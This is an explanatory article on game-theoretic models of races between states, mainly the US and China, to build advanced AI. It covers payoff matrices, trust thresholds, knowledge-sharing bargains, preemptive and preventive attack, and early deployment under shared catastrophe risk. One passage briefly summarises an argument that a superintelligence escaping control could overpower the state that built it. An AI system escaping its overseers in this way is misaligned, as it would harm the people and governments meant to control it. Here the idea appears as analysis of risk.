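# Game-theoretic models of preemption in races between states to develop advanced AI

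## What is a model of an AI race, and what counts as preemption in one?

A model of an AI race is a small mathematical game in which two or more rivals, usually states and sometimes firms, decide how fast or how carefully to develop advanced AI. Most authors have the United States and China in mind. The rivals are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically and militarily relevant tasks. Researchers use these models to find when rivals will race even though all would do better by holding back, and when one gains by moving before the others. Moving first in this way is called preemption, but economists and military strategists use the word for quite different acts.

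The belief that a great deal depends on being first to develop advanced AI has reached the top of the American government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. How much a government loses by going slowly depends on how fast its rival goes, and the same is true for the rival. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, which is why people use it to analyse AI races.

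*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant domain). The critics grant that both superpowers might be better off if both paused, but argue that no pause is feasible because each would still gain by continuing while the other paused. Whether they are right depends on the size of the prize, the size of the danger and the odds of winning from behind. Anyone who uses a formal model to argue the point has to put values on all three.

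### The parts of a race model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, contains one of the simplest models of an AI race. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

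The country that finishes first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B. B is positive in this model because a country that comes second can still adopt the technology. The gap A − B is the first-mover advantage. Some authors think this gap could be enormous. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the second country's payoff at roughly zero, reasoning that the winner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

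The model represents the effect of speed with x, the chance (between 0 and ½) that the slower side still wins when its rival accelerates. Suppose winning is worth A = 100, losing is worth B = 40, and x = 0.3. The slower side then expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 and the faster side expects 82, before accounting for harm from an accident. When x is close to ½, accelerating gives a side almost no advantage.

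That cost is K, the shared catastrophe cost, which is the loss that both winner and loser suffer if anyone deploys an unsafe AGI. Researchers model this loss differently, which matters when comparing their values of K. Abraham and colleagues subtract K from both payoffs whenever AGI arrives and at least one side has accelerated, so their K is best read as an average over outcomes with and without a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues treat catastrophe as an event that racing causes with 15 percent probability. For a player who cares only about expected payoffs, a 15 percent chance of losing 100 is the same as a certain loss of 15, so a K of 15 in the first model may describe the same danger as a K of 100 in the second.

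A model must also specify what each side knows. Private information is what one side knows about its own progress or intentions and the other can only estimate. Choosing at the same time does not by itself create private information. In the RAND model, neither country sees the other's choice, but both know all the payoffs and probabilities, so neither has private information. Real governments know less than this. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong.

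The last ingredient is time. Some models consist of a single decision, while in others the rivals choose again in every round and AGI arrives in each round with probability h. At h = 0.1, the wait is ten rounds on average. Players in these models multiply a future payoff by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. At δ = 0.9 per year, 100 units ten years from now count as about 35 today, and at δ = 0.5 as about 0.1.

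The two numbers are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that a game of indefinite length can be treated as having either a fixed chance of ending or a fixed discount rate. In a race to AGI, the two are only partly equivalent. A higher h reduces the value of whatever the rivals collect along the way, as greater impatience would, but it also brings the prize closer.

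The table lists the common notation with the letters that the sources use.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the first to reach AGI | A in Abraham and colleagues; fixed at 1 in Roussel and colleagues |
| B | Payoff to the second | B in Abraham and colleagues; 1 − W in Roussel and colleagues; S in Tan |
| x | Slower side's chance of winning | x in Abraham and colleagues |
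| K | Shared catastrophe cost | c in Abraham and colleagues; C in Roussel and colleagues; D in Tan |
| δ | Discount factor | No separate letter in Abraham and colleagues |
| h | Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | 1 − p in Abraham and colleagues |

### Three games that people see in the race

A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies these stable outcomes but does not predict which one the friends will reach, and a stable outcome can be a bad one.

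When two players have two choices each, four payoffs describe the game. Game theorists label them T (temptation) for racing while the other holds back, R (reward) for both holding back, P (punishment) for both racing, and S (sucker's payoff) for holding back while the other races. The order of these payoffs distinguishes the standard games. In the next table, the numbers for the stag hunt and Chicken come from *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), and those for the prisoner's dilemma are illustrative.

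| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt (a coordination game) | R highest, S lowest | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 1, 0, −10, −1 | One races and the other holds back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy. A side that races gets 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back. A promise to hold back is worth little, since each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep its promise.

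The stag hunt takes its name from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. In this model, neither side wants to race if its rival is holding back, so each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With the numbers in the table, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version (T = 3, R = 4, P = 3, S = 0) in which the required probability rises to three in four. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore end up racing, and inspections or other ways to check on each other may be enough to prevent it.

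In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will not, so each gains by convincing the other that they will never swerve. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver chooses at random whether to swerve. With the payoffs above, each swerves nine times in ten, so neither swerves in one encounter in a hundred.

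Commentators have applied all three games to AI. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, starts with the prisoner's dilemma, decides that Chicken fits better, and ends by hoping that Washington and Beijing will switch to a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took a more systematic approach, using a language model to match entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. Of 1,612 entries, 604 involved genuine strategic interaction, and the model matched each of these to three games on average. The researchers had asked for inclusive matching, which raises the average, but a verbal description of a rivalry is still not enough to determine which game it is.

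The payoffs determine what kind of game a race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a single round pays T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe development is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. Game theorists call this order Deadlock, and a single round of it contains no dilemma. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance that they escape ruin, so mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent. Abraham and colleagues likewise get either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game from a single model, depending on how K compares with the gain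 from speeding up.

### Three acts called preemption

Suppose a state, Norland, has a powerful AI system that its engineers want to test for another year, and it would let them if it had no rival. But another state, Westmark, will have a comparable system in six months, so Norland switches its own on after five. This is early deployment, which economists call preemption. A state puts a system into use sooner than it would without a rival, but does not attack anyone. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on patent races and the adoption of new technology, which Tan extends to AGI.

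In another version of the story, Norland intercepts orders for a cyberattack that will shut down its power grid and military networks within two days, and it bombs the data centres from which Westmark would launch it. That is a preemptive attack, a strike made because the rival's own attack appears imminent. If Norland would lose 100 by being hit first, 60 by striking first and nothing in peace, it gains by striking once it puts the chance of an attack above 60 percent. Westmark can make the same calculation. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, investigated whether two rational players could end up at war this way, with each side's fear increasing the other's. Most later models of the problem derive from that paper.

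In a third version, Westmark is not planning an attack, but Norland's analysts think that within two years it will have a system that would let it dictate terms, so Norland wrecks the project now. This is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall and colleagues trace the link between shifting power and war back to Thucydides. The core of the modern theory is the commitment problem, in which a state that will soon be stronger cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Burdette and Demelash apply this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A preventive attacker has to guess more than a preemptive one. If Norland thinks that Westmark's project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, and that a successful Westmark would have a 50 percent chance of turning on it, the danger is only 35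 percent, and given the figures above Norland should wait.

*Striking First*, a study of American policy after the attacks of September 2001, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the model of preemption and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility as a classic preventive attack. Governments blur the distinction, sometimes to their advantage. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 promised to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of an enemy attack remained uncertain, and Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, complains that the whole debate that followed was about prevention. The AI literature also uses the term loosely. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for any situation in which racing by both sides is the only stable outcome, even though neither side attacks the other or has to deploy early.

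The distinction matters because a model of one act leaves out the quantities that decide the others. A model of early deployment contains dates, a prize and the danger of an untested system, but no term for whether bombs or malware could destroy Westmark's project, or for how Westmark would respond. Tan concludes that a larger K does not delay deployment once a race is under way. Even if that is correct, that result does not cover whether Norland will attack. K may well have a different effect on that decision, since a state that would share in the catastrophe has one more reason to stop its rival's unsafe project, by treaty or by sabotage. Different players also tend to have reason to choose each act. Only a state that already has a working system can deploy it early, whereas the usual motive for preventive attack is the expectation of falling behind, so a single lead could push Norland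 to rush and Westmark to attempt sabotage. The remedies differ too. Hardened networks and data centres that can survive a first strike would calm the crisis in the second story, but would not give the engineers in the first the year of tests they still need.

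## When does a state gain by speeding up?

A state can move first by shifting money, people and computing power from safety research to making its systems more capable, rather than by attacking a rival or switching on a system before it is ready. This improves its odds of reaching AGI first but makes a disaster more likely. Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on how much it improves those odds, how much better it is to come first than second, and how much of the danger the state would remove by holding back. Most disagreements over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma are, usually without people saying so, disagreements about one of these three factors.

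### The game step by step

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries that choose the same pace each have an even chance of reaching AGI first. If x is the slower country's chance of getting there first and K is the loss to both countries if either accelerates, a country can expect the following.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − K |
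| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − K | (A + B)/2 − K |

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. If both countries hold back, each has an expected payoff of 6. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and since first place is worth 8 more than second, this improvement is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In general, the improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). But accelerating also imposes K on both countries, so the country gains overall only if the improvement is worth more than K.

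| Choices | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 6.6 against 3.4 | 5.6 against 2.4 | −8.4 against −11.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each | −10 each |

At K = 1, a country that accelerates gets 6.6 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if its rival accelerates. Accelerating is therefore the dominant strategy, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than K.

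At K = 2, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 6 instead of 5.6) and to accelerate if its rival accelerates (4 instead of 2.4). Both countries holding back and both accelerating are now equilibria, so the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt.

Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however large K is. At K = 16, two accelerating countries expect −10 each, but if one of them held back instead, it would expect −11.6. One racer is enough to incur the whole of K, so a country whose rival has accelerated cannot avoid that loss by holding back and would only give up its even chance of winning.

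Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. It may be wrong if two rushed projects are much more likely to cause a disaster than one. Suppose one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 1 and two racers lower it by 3, with the other RAND payoffs unchanged. Accelerating alone still yields 6.6, but a country whose rival accelerates now gets 3.4 by holding back and only 3 by joining in. This makes the race a game of Chicken. If the reductions are 2 and 4 instead, each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither races. The RAND report does not include these calculations. Its appendix finds Chicken only under conditions it describes as unrealistic, such as the slower country being more likely to win.

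The two governments may also disagree about K, another complication that Abraham and colleagues leave for later. With their payoffs, the outcome then depends on the lower estimate. If one government puts K at 1 and the other puts it at 4, the first will accelerate whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will accelerate too, and by its own estimate it will get 2 instead of 6. So convincing only one superpower that the danger is serious is not enough to prevent a race.

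### How sure a state must be of its rival

In the coordination game, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. How confident it has to be follows from the RAND payoffs, although the report does not work it out. Speeding up is worth 1.6 to a country whatever its rival does, because it adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning in either case. It costs the country K only if the rival was going to hold back, since otherwise the rival has already incurred K. If q is the believed chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

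q > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/K.

At K = 2 the required confidence is 80 percent, and at K = 16 it is 10 percent. If K is below 1.6, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so no level of confidence is enough. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues, without mathematics, that a state has good reason to restrain itself only when it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too.

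In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In the model's terms, he was claiming that q, the probability that China holds back, is low. Even moderate distrust is a good reason to race if K is 2, but if K is 16, racing would be justified only if Sacks were more than 90 percent sure that China was racing too.

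In the formula, inspections raise q, while evidence that AGI is dangerous raises K and so reduces the confidence that a state needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if someone can punish cheating, which is possible when the countries choose again in every round.

Each government must also consider whether its rival trusts it. At K = 2, a government that would much prefer restraint should still accelerate if it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival will race out of mistrust. In the model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, 2026), each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then begins choosing between complying, racing openly and cheating in secret. A government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to others that they are holding back. Restraint can therefore fail even when both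 sides want it, because one doubts that the other will make its industry visible.

### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead, whereas the countries in the RAND model start level. Each state either races or pauses, and K may be larger than A, which is fixed at 1. Only a winner that raced faces the 15 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence, so there is no catastrophe if a paused state wins, even if its rival was racing. A state can therefore make everyone safer by pausing while its rival races, which is not possible in the RAND model.

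Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to development, but in their equations one of two paused states still wins. The pause they model is closer to a slow race without accidents, which the leader can expect to win.

If both states go at the same pace, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's lead. If the two states are level and σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, so x is 0.18.

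Two conditions determine what a state should do. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

K ≥ ((A − B)/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both go at the same pace. If its rival races, it should still pause when

K ≥ (0.85(A − B)/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1.

The second threshold is always higher than the first. Together they produce four possible outcomes, which the paper calls Safe Harmony (both states pause), Preemption (both race), Trust (a trust game, where both pausing and both racing are stable) and Subversion (the leader pauses while the laggard races). The table gives the values of K that lead to each outcome, calculated from the formulas for a few cases.

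| Case | Both race | Trust game | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, B = 0, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Same, but B = 0.3 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Leader has a 73% chance at equal pace, B = 0, σ = 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
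| Leader has an 88% chance at equal pace, B = 0, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier, as in the RAND model. Greater uncertainty (σ) also makes a pause easier, but the paper's explanation of this does not quite match its formulas. The paper interprets σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formulas, though, someone always wins, and a larger σ only makes the outcome depend more on luck. Speed is therefore worth less, which is the same as raising x.

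Roussel and colleagues write that when two states have nearly equal capabilities, the dominant outcome is that both race, and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. An essay in the national security publication Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at around the same time and the balance between them would survive.

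For the values in the table, the formulas match the essay more than the authors' own description. At K = 2, level states can maintain a mutual pause, but states with a moderate gap between them cannot. A laggard with a 27 percent chance of winning can raise it to 62 percent by racing while the leader pauses. The leader foresees this and races too. With a larger lead, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it keeps a 62 percent chance of a safe win even if the laggard races. The laggard then races alone, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

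Still, a pause between level states depends on trust over a wide range of K, because racing also remains stable until K reaches 8.9. When the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, both states pause once K passes 3.6, and neither has to trust the other.

### Paying the laggard to hold back

A leader that would pause if the laggard stopped racing might offer the laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, investigates when the leader can secure that restraint by sharing knowledge.

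In this model, two states accumulate AI knowledge over many rounds. A state that does research pays for it, sometimes makes a useful discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may complete transformative AI, the paper's term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every round and the loser suffers a loss.

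Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, both resume racing permanently. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but receives tested knowledge without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to finish first and faces one fewer source of accidents.

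Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each round, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the decisive one, and in every round after the race the winner gains 1 and the other state loses 4. The bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has so little fear of being overtaken that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are so valuable that even a laggard hopelessly far behind would keep doing research. When they are less valuable, a large enough gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts a deal or drops out.

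The example also contains an exception to the rule that a smaller prize favours restraint. If the loser's penalty is only 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard will accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader will never offer it because it no longer has enough to fear from a race to make sharing worthwhile.

The leader often finds it harder to get the laggard to stop racing by paying money than by sharing knowledge. If the laggard takes payments and does no research, the gap widens until it can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this, so it never agrees to stop. A single large payment in advance does not help, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge avoids this commitment problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Money works better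 for some other parameter values, particularly when discoveries are rare and the leader would have to keep paying for a long time.

Stafford and Trager find that the knowledge bargain can survive even if the leader cannot detect the laggard's secret research or, in a separate version, if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to prohibit the spread of nuclear weapons technology, but several countries close to building a bomb refused to accept a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them unless they got something in return. The final text of 1968 promised them peaceful nuclear technology. However, some historical work denies that the United States intended such a bargain, and some studies have found that states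 receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

For AI, the arrangement would require the leader to keep its rival close behind. American policy currently does roughly the opposite, since US-led restrictions prevent China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, a threat to widen the gap makes the laggard more willing to settle but gives the leader less reason to honor the deal.

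### Which game are the superpowers playing?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, argues against the common belief that each superpower should race whatever the other does. It quotes two people who hold that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently. He thought any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if AGI is as dangerous as pessimists believe, building it is already using it, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above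 50 percent.

This argument is partly about payoffs and partly about trust. If losing is permanent, A − B is very large, and racing may well be dominant. But Aschenbrenner's point about breaking out of an agreement is mostly a reason to expect cheating, which means a low q. Two states that race because neither trusts the other may be in a stag hunt and failing to cooperate, in which case better inspections could help them.

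In the LessWrong essay's simple model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If someone does, the builder may lose control of it, in which case everyone loses K. Otherwise the winner gains A at the loser's expense, so B = −A. A state that builds alone therefore expects less than 0 once the chance of losing control is greater than A/(A + K). If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent, Ash's figure. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The essay notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

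That is correct, but the fear of losing affects how much trust a stag hunt requires. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is 20 percent. On the essay's payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it must be at least 62 percent sure. At the crossover, where the chance of losing control is 10 percent, it would have to be completely certain. An agreement that the essay describes as feasible in principle may therefore require more confidence than any inspector could provide.

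One reader also questioned the ratio of 9 to 1, because the winner might gain the resources of a large part of the universe to use according to its own values, so winning could be as good as extinction would be bad. The reader added that an individual leader might see AGI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Someone who thought this way would prefer restraint only if the chance of doom were much higher.

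An earlier paper, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), starts from an assumption made by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals would have reason to go to war to stop the project, a system that escaped control could overpower the state that built it, and the few people in charge of a system that obeyed could overturn their own country's democracy. The RAND model treats the prize, A − B, and the danger, K, as independent, but this argument implies that a large prize brings a large danger with it. That is plausible, but it does not settle which game results. If A − B and K both double, the confidence that restraint requires stays the same, and it falls only if K grows faster than A − B.

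Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. Their table, read in the usual order, swaps those last two payoffs, which would make cooperation dominant, but their text makes clear that they mean the defector to get the 2. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect.

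Another example in the same paper favors building superintelligence. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 percent. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. With a 10 percent risk of losing control, it should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China will too. The level of trust needed to hold back differs so much between the paper's table and this example because racing alone is a disaster for the racer in the table but has a 90 percent chance of going well in the example.

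The trust dilemma also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, so a state that is safe from its rival gains little by dominating it. A government that values dominance for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which suggests that this possibility is worth taking seriously.

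Two later works also find that the shared danger makes restraint possible. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, this is true only if K exceeds the gain from speeding up and each state has enough confidence in the other. It would be true without any trust only if a second racer added enough danger of its own. Martin and Kelly's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier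 (Part II)*, addresses confidence by arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI development.

The case that racing is dominant may be stronger for companies than for states. *Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone"), a 2026 column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, argues that a company that slows down loses customers, staff and capital, perhaps irreversibly, while much of the risk from a badly adjusted model falls on third parties. A player that bears only part of the harm it causes has a smaller K than society does. If the harm to society from a disaster is 16 but the company counts only 1 of that, it faces the prisoner's dilemma at K = 1, even if its executives worry about the harm to others.

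Arbel and Tokson (2026) instead dispute the value of winning. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running. If the country that comes second can get nearly as much as the winner, a state has little reason to speed up. With A = 10, B = 9 and x = 0.3, speeding up is worth only 0.2, and if K = 2, a state should hold back when it sees more than a 10 percent chance that its rival will also hold back.

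## When does fear of coming second lead to deployment before a system is safe?

A state that has built a powerful AI system must decide when to deploy it. Longer testing makes an accident less likely but gives a rival more time to deploy first. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, mostly by asking when firms should build a factory or start a research project. Their work explains why waiting is often more valuable than it seems, and how competition can eliminate that value.

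*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected profit worth $386 today. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids the risk of being stuck with a factory that loses money.

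The firm gains by waiting because it cannot recover the $800 and will know more next year. The usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting, as McDonald and Siegel (1982) pointed out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. Economists call such opportunities real options, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option to buy a share later. Deploying AGI fits this description well, because it may be impossible to recall a system that has escaped control, and another year of tests could show whether it is likely to escape.

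### How a rival uses up the value of waiting

Pindyck mentions an exception, where a firm may be unable to wait because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms compete in this way, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. If leading on some date were more profitable than following, each firm would want to move just before that date, and the first move would come earlier and earlier until the advantage was gone.

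In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) work through an example in which two identical firms can each pay 100 to enter a new market where demand rises and falls at random. By their formulas, a firm with no rival would enter once an index of demand reached 8.2. With a rival, one firm would enter at 6.26, the level at which leading and following are worth the same, and the other would wait until 12.32.

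If demand already stands at 8 when the game begins, leading is worth 39, following is worth 28, and entering together is worth 14 to each firm. Two firms that cannot coordinate will choose at random, and in nearly 30 percent of cases both enter at once, which neither wanted. On average each firm gets 28, no more than it would get by following.

Competition does not always make rivals move earlier. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies two firms that can each start research on the same patent. If research succeeds almost immediately, the first firm to start is nearly certain to win, so it starts as soon as the patent is worth the cost of the research. When success takes longer, both firms may wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each knows that starting would prompt the other to start too. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that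 two firms can both adopt late if moving first gains them little. But even when both firms could wait, Weeds finds a second stable outcome in which one firm rushes only because it fears that the other will.

Coming second can be an advantage. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (Huisman and Kort, 2003), a firm that waits may get a better technology than the firm that went first. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the second firm learns from the first one's investment, so each may hold out in the hope that the other will go first. If AGI worked this way, states would prefer to let a rival deploy it first and find out whether it was safe. But that information would be of little use to a state if the rival's failure destroyed them both.

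### The suicide region

Tan builds a model around this shared failure. The paper first appeared in December 2025, with a revision in May 2026. Two states can each deploy an AGI of value V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states lose K. If it is safe, the follower receives a share s of the value and the leader receives the rest, so A = (1 − s)V and B = sV. The expected payoffs are

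leader: π(1 − s)V − (1 − π)K − I

follower: πsV − (1 − π)K.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)K, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two payoffs. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In a race where the winner takes everything (s = 0), leading is better than following by πV − I, however terrible a catastrophe would be.

This calculation gives the first of the three thresholds in the table below, where I = 1, π = 0.8 and s = 0.

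| V must exceed this for | Formula | K = 20 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading to be better than following (preemption) | I/π | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The leader to expect a gain (break-even) | (I + (1 − π)K)/π | 6.25 | 51.25 |
| The two states together to expect a gain (social) | (I + 2(1 − π)K)/π | 11.25 | 101.25 |

Suppose V = 3 and K = 20. The leader expects 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6, and the follower expects −4. Each state would rather deploy than come second, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the preemption and break-even thresholds the suicide region. Here it runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25, but if K is 200 it extends to V = 51.25. Greater danger doesn't change the preemption threshold, but it widens the range of values at which states deploy at an expected loss.

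The social threshold is higher still, because a deploying state counts its own loss of K but not its rival's. A state that waited until it expected a gain would still deploy too early for the two states together. Tan leaves out the rest of the world, and counting the rest of the world's losses would raise the social threshold further.

These conclusions follow from the thresholds, but two of the formulas printed in the paper do not. According to Proposition 2, the suicide region exists when K > (πV(1 − 2s) − I)/(1 − π). Neither threshold depends on V, so V cannot belong in this condition. At V = 10 it would require K to be above 35, yet the table shows a wide region at K = 20. Comparing the two thresholds correctly gives

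K > sI/((1 − 2s)(1 − π)).

With a follower's share of zero, the region therefore exists for every positive K. According to Proposition 3, the size of the region is the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold, and it grows with K. But that difference is negative and falls as K rises. The break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold grows by (1 − π)/π for each extra unit of K, or 0.25 in the example. Correcting the two slips leaves Tan's verbal argument intact.

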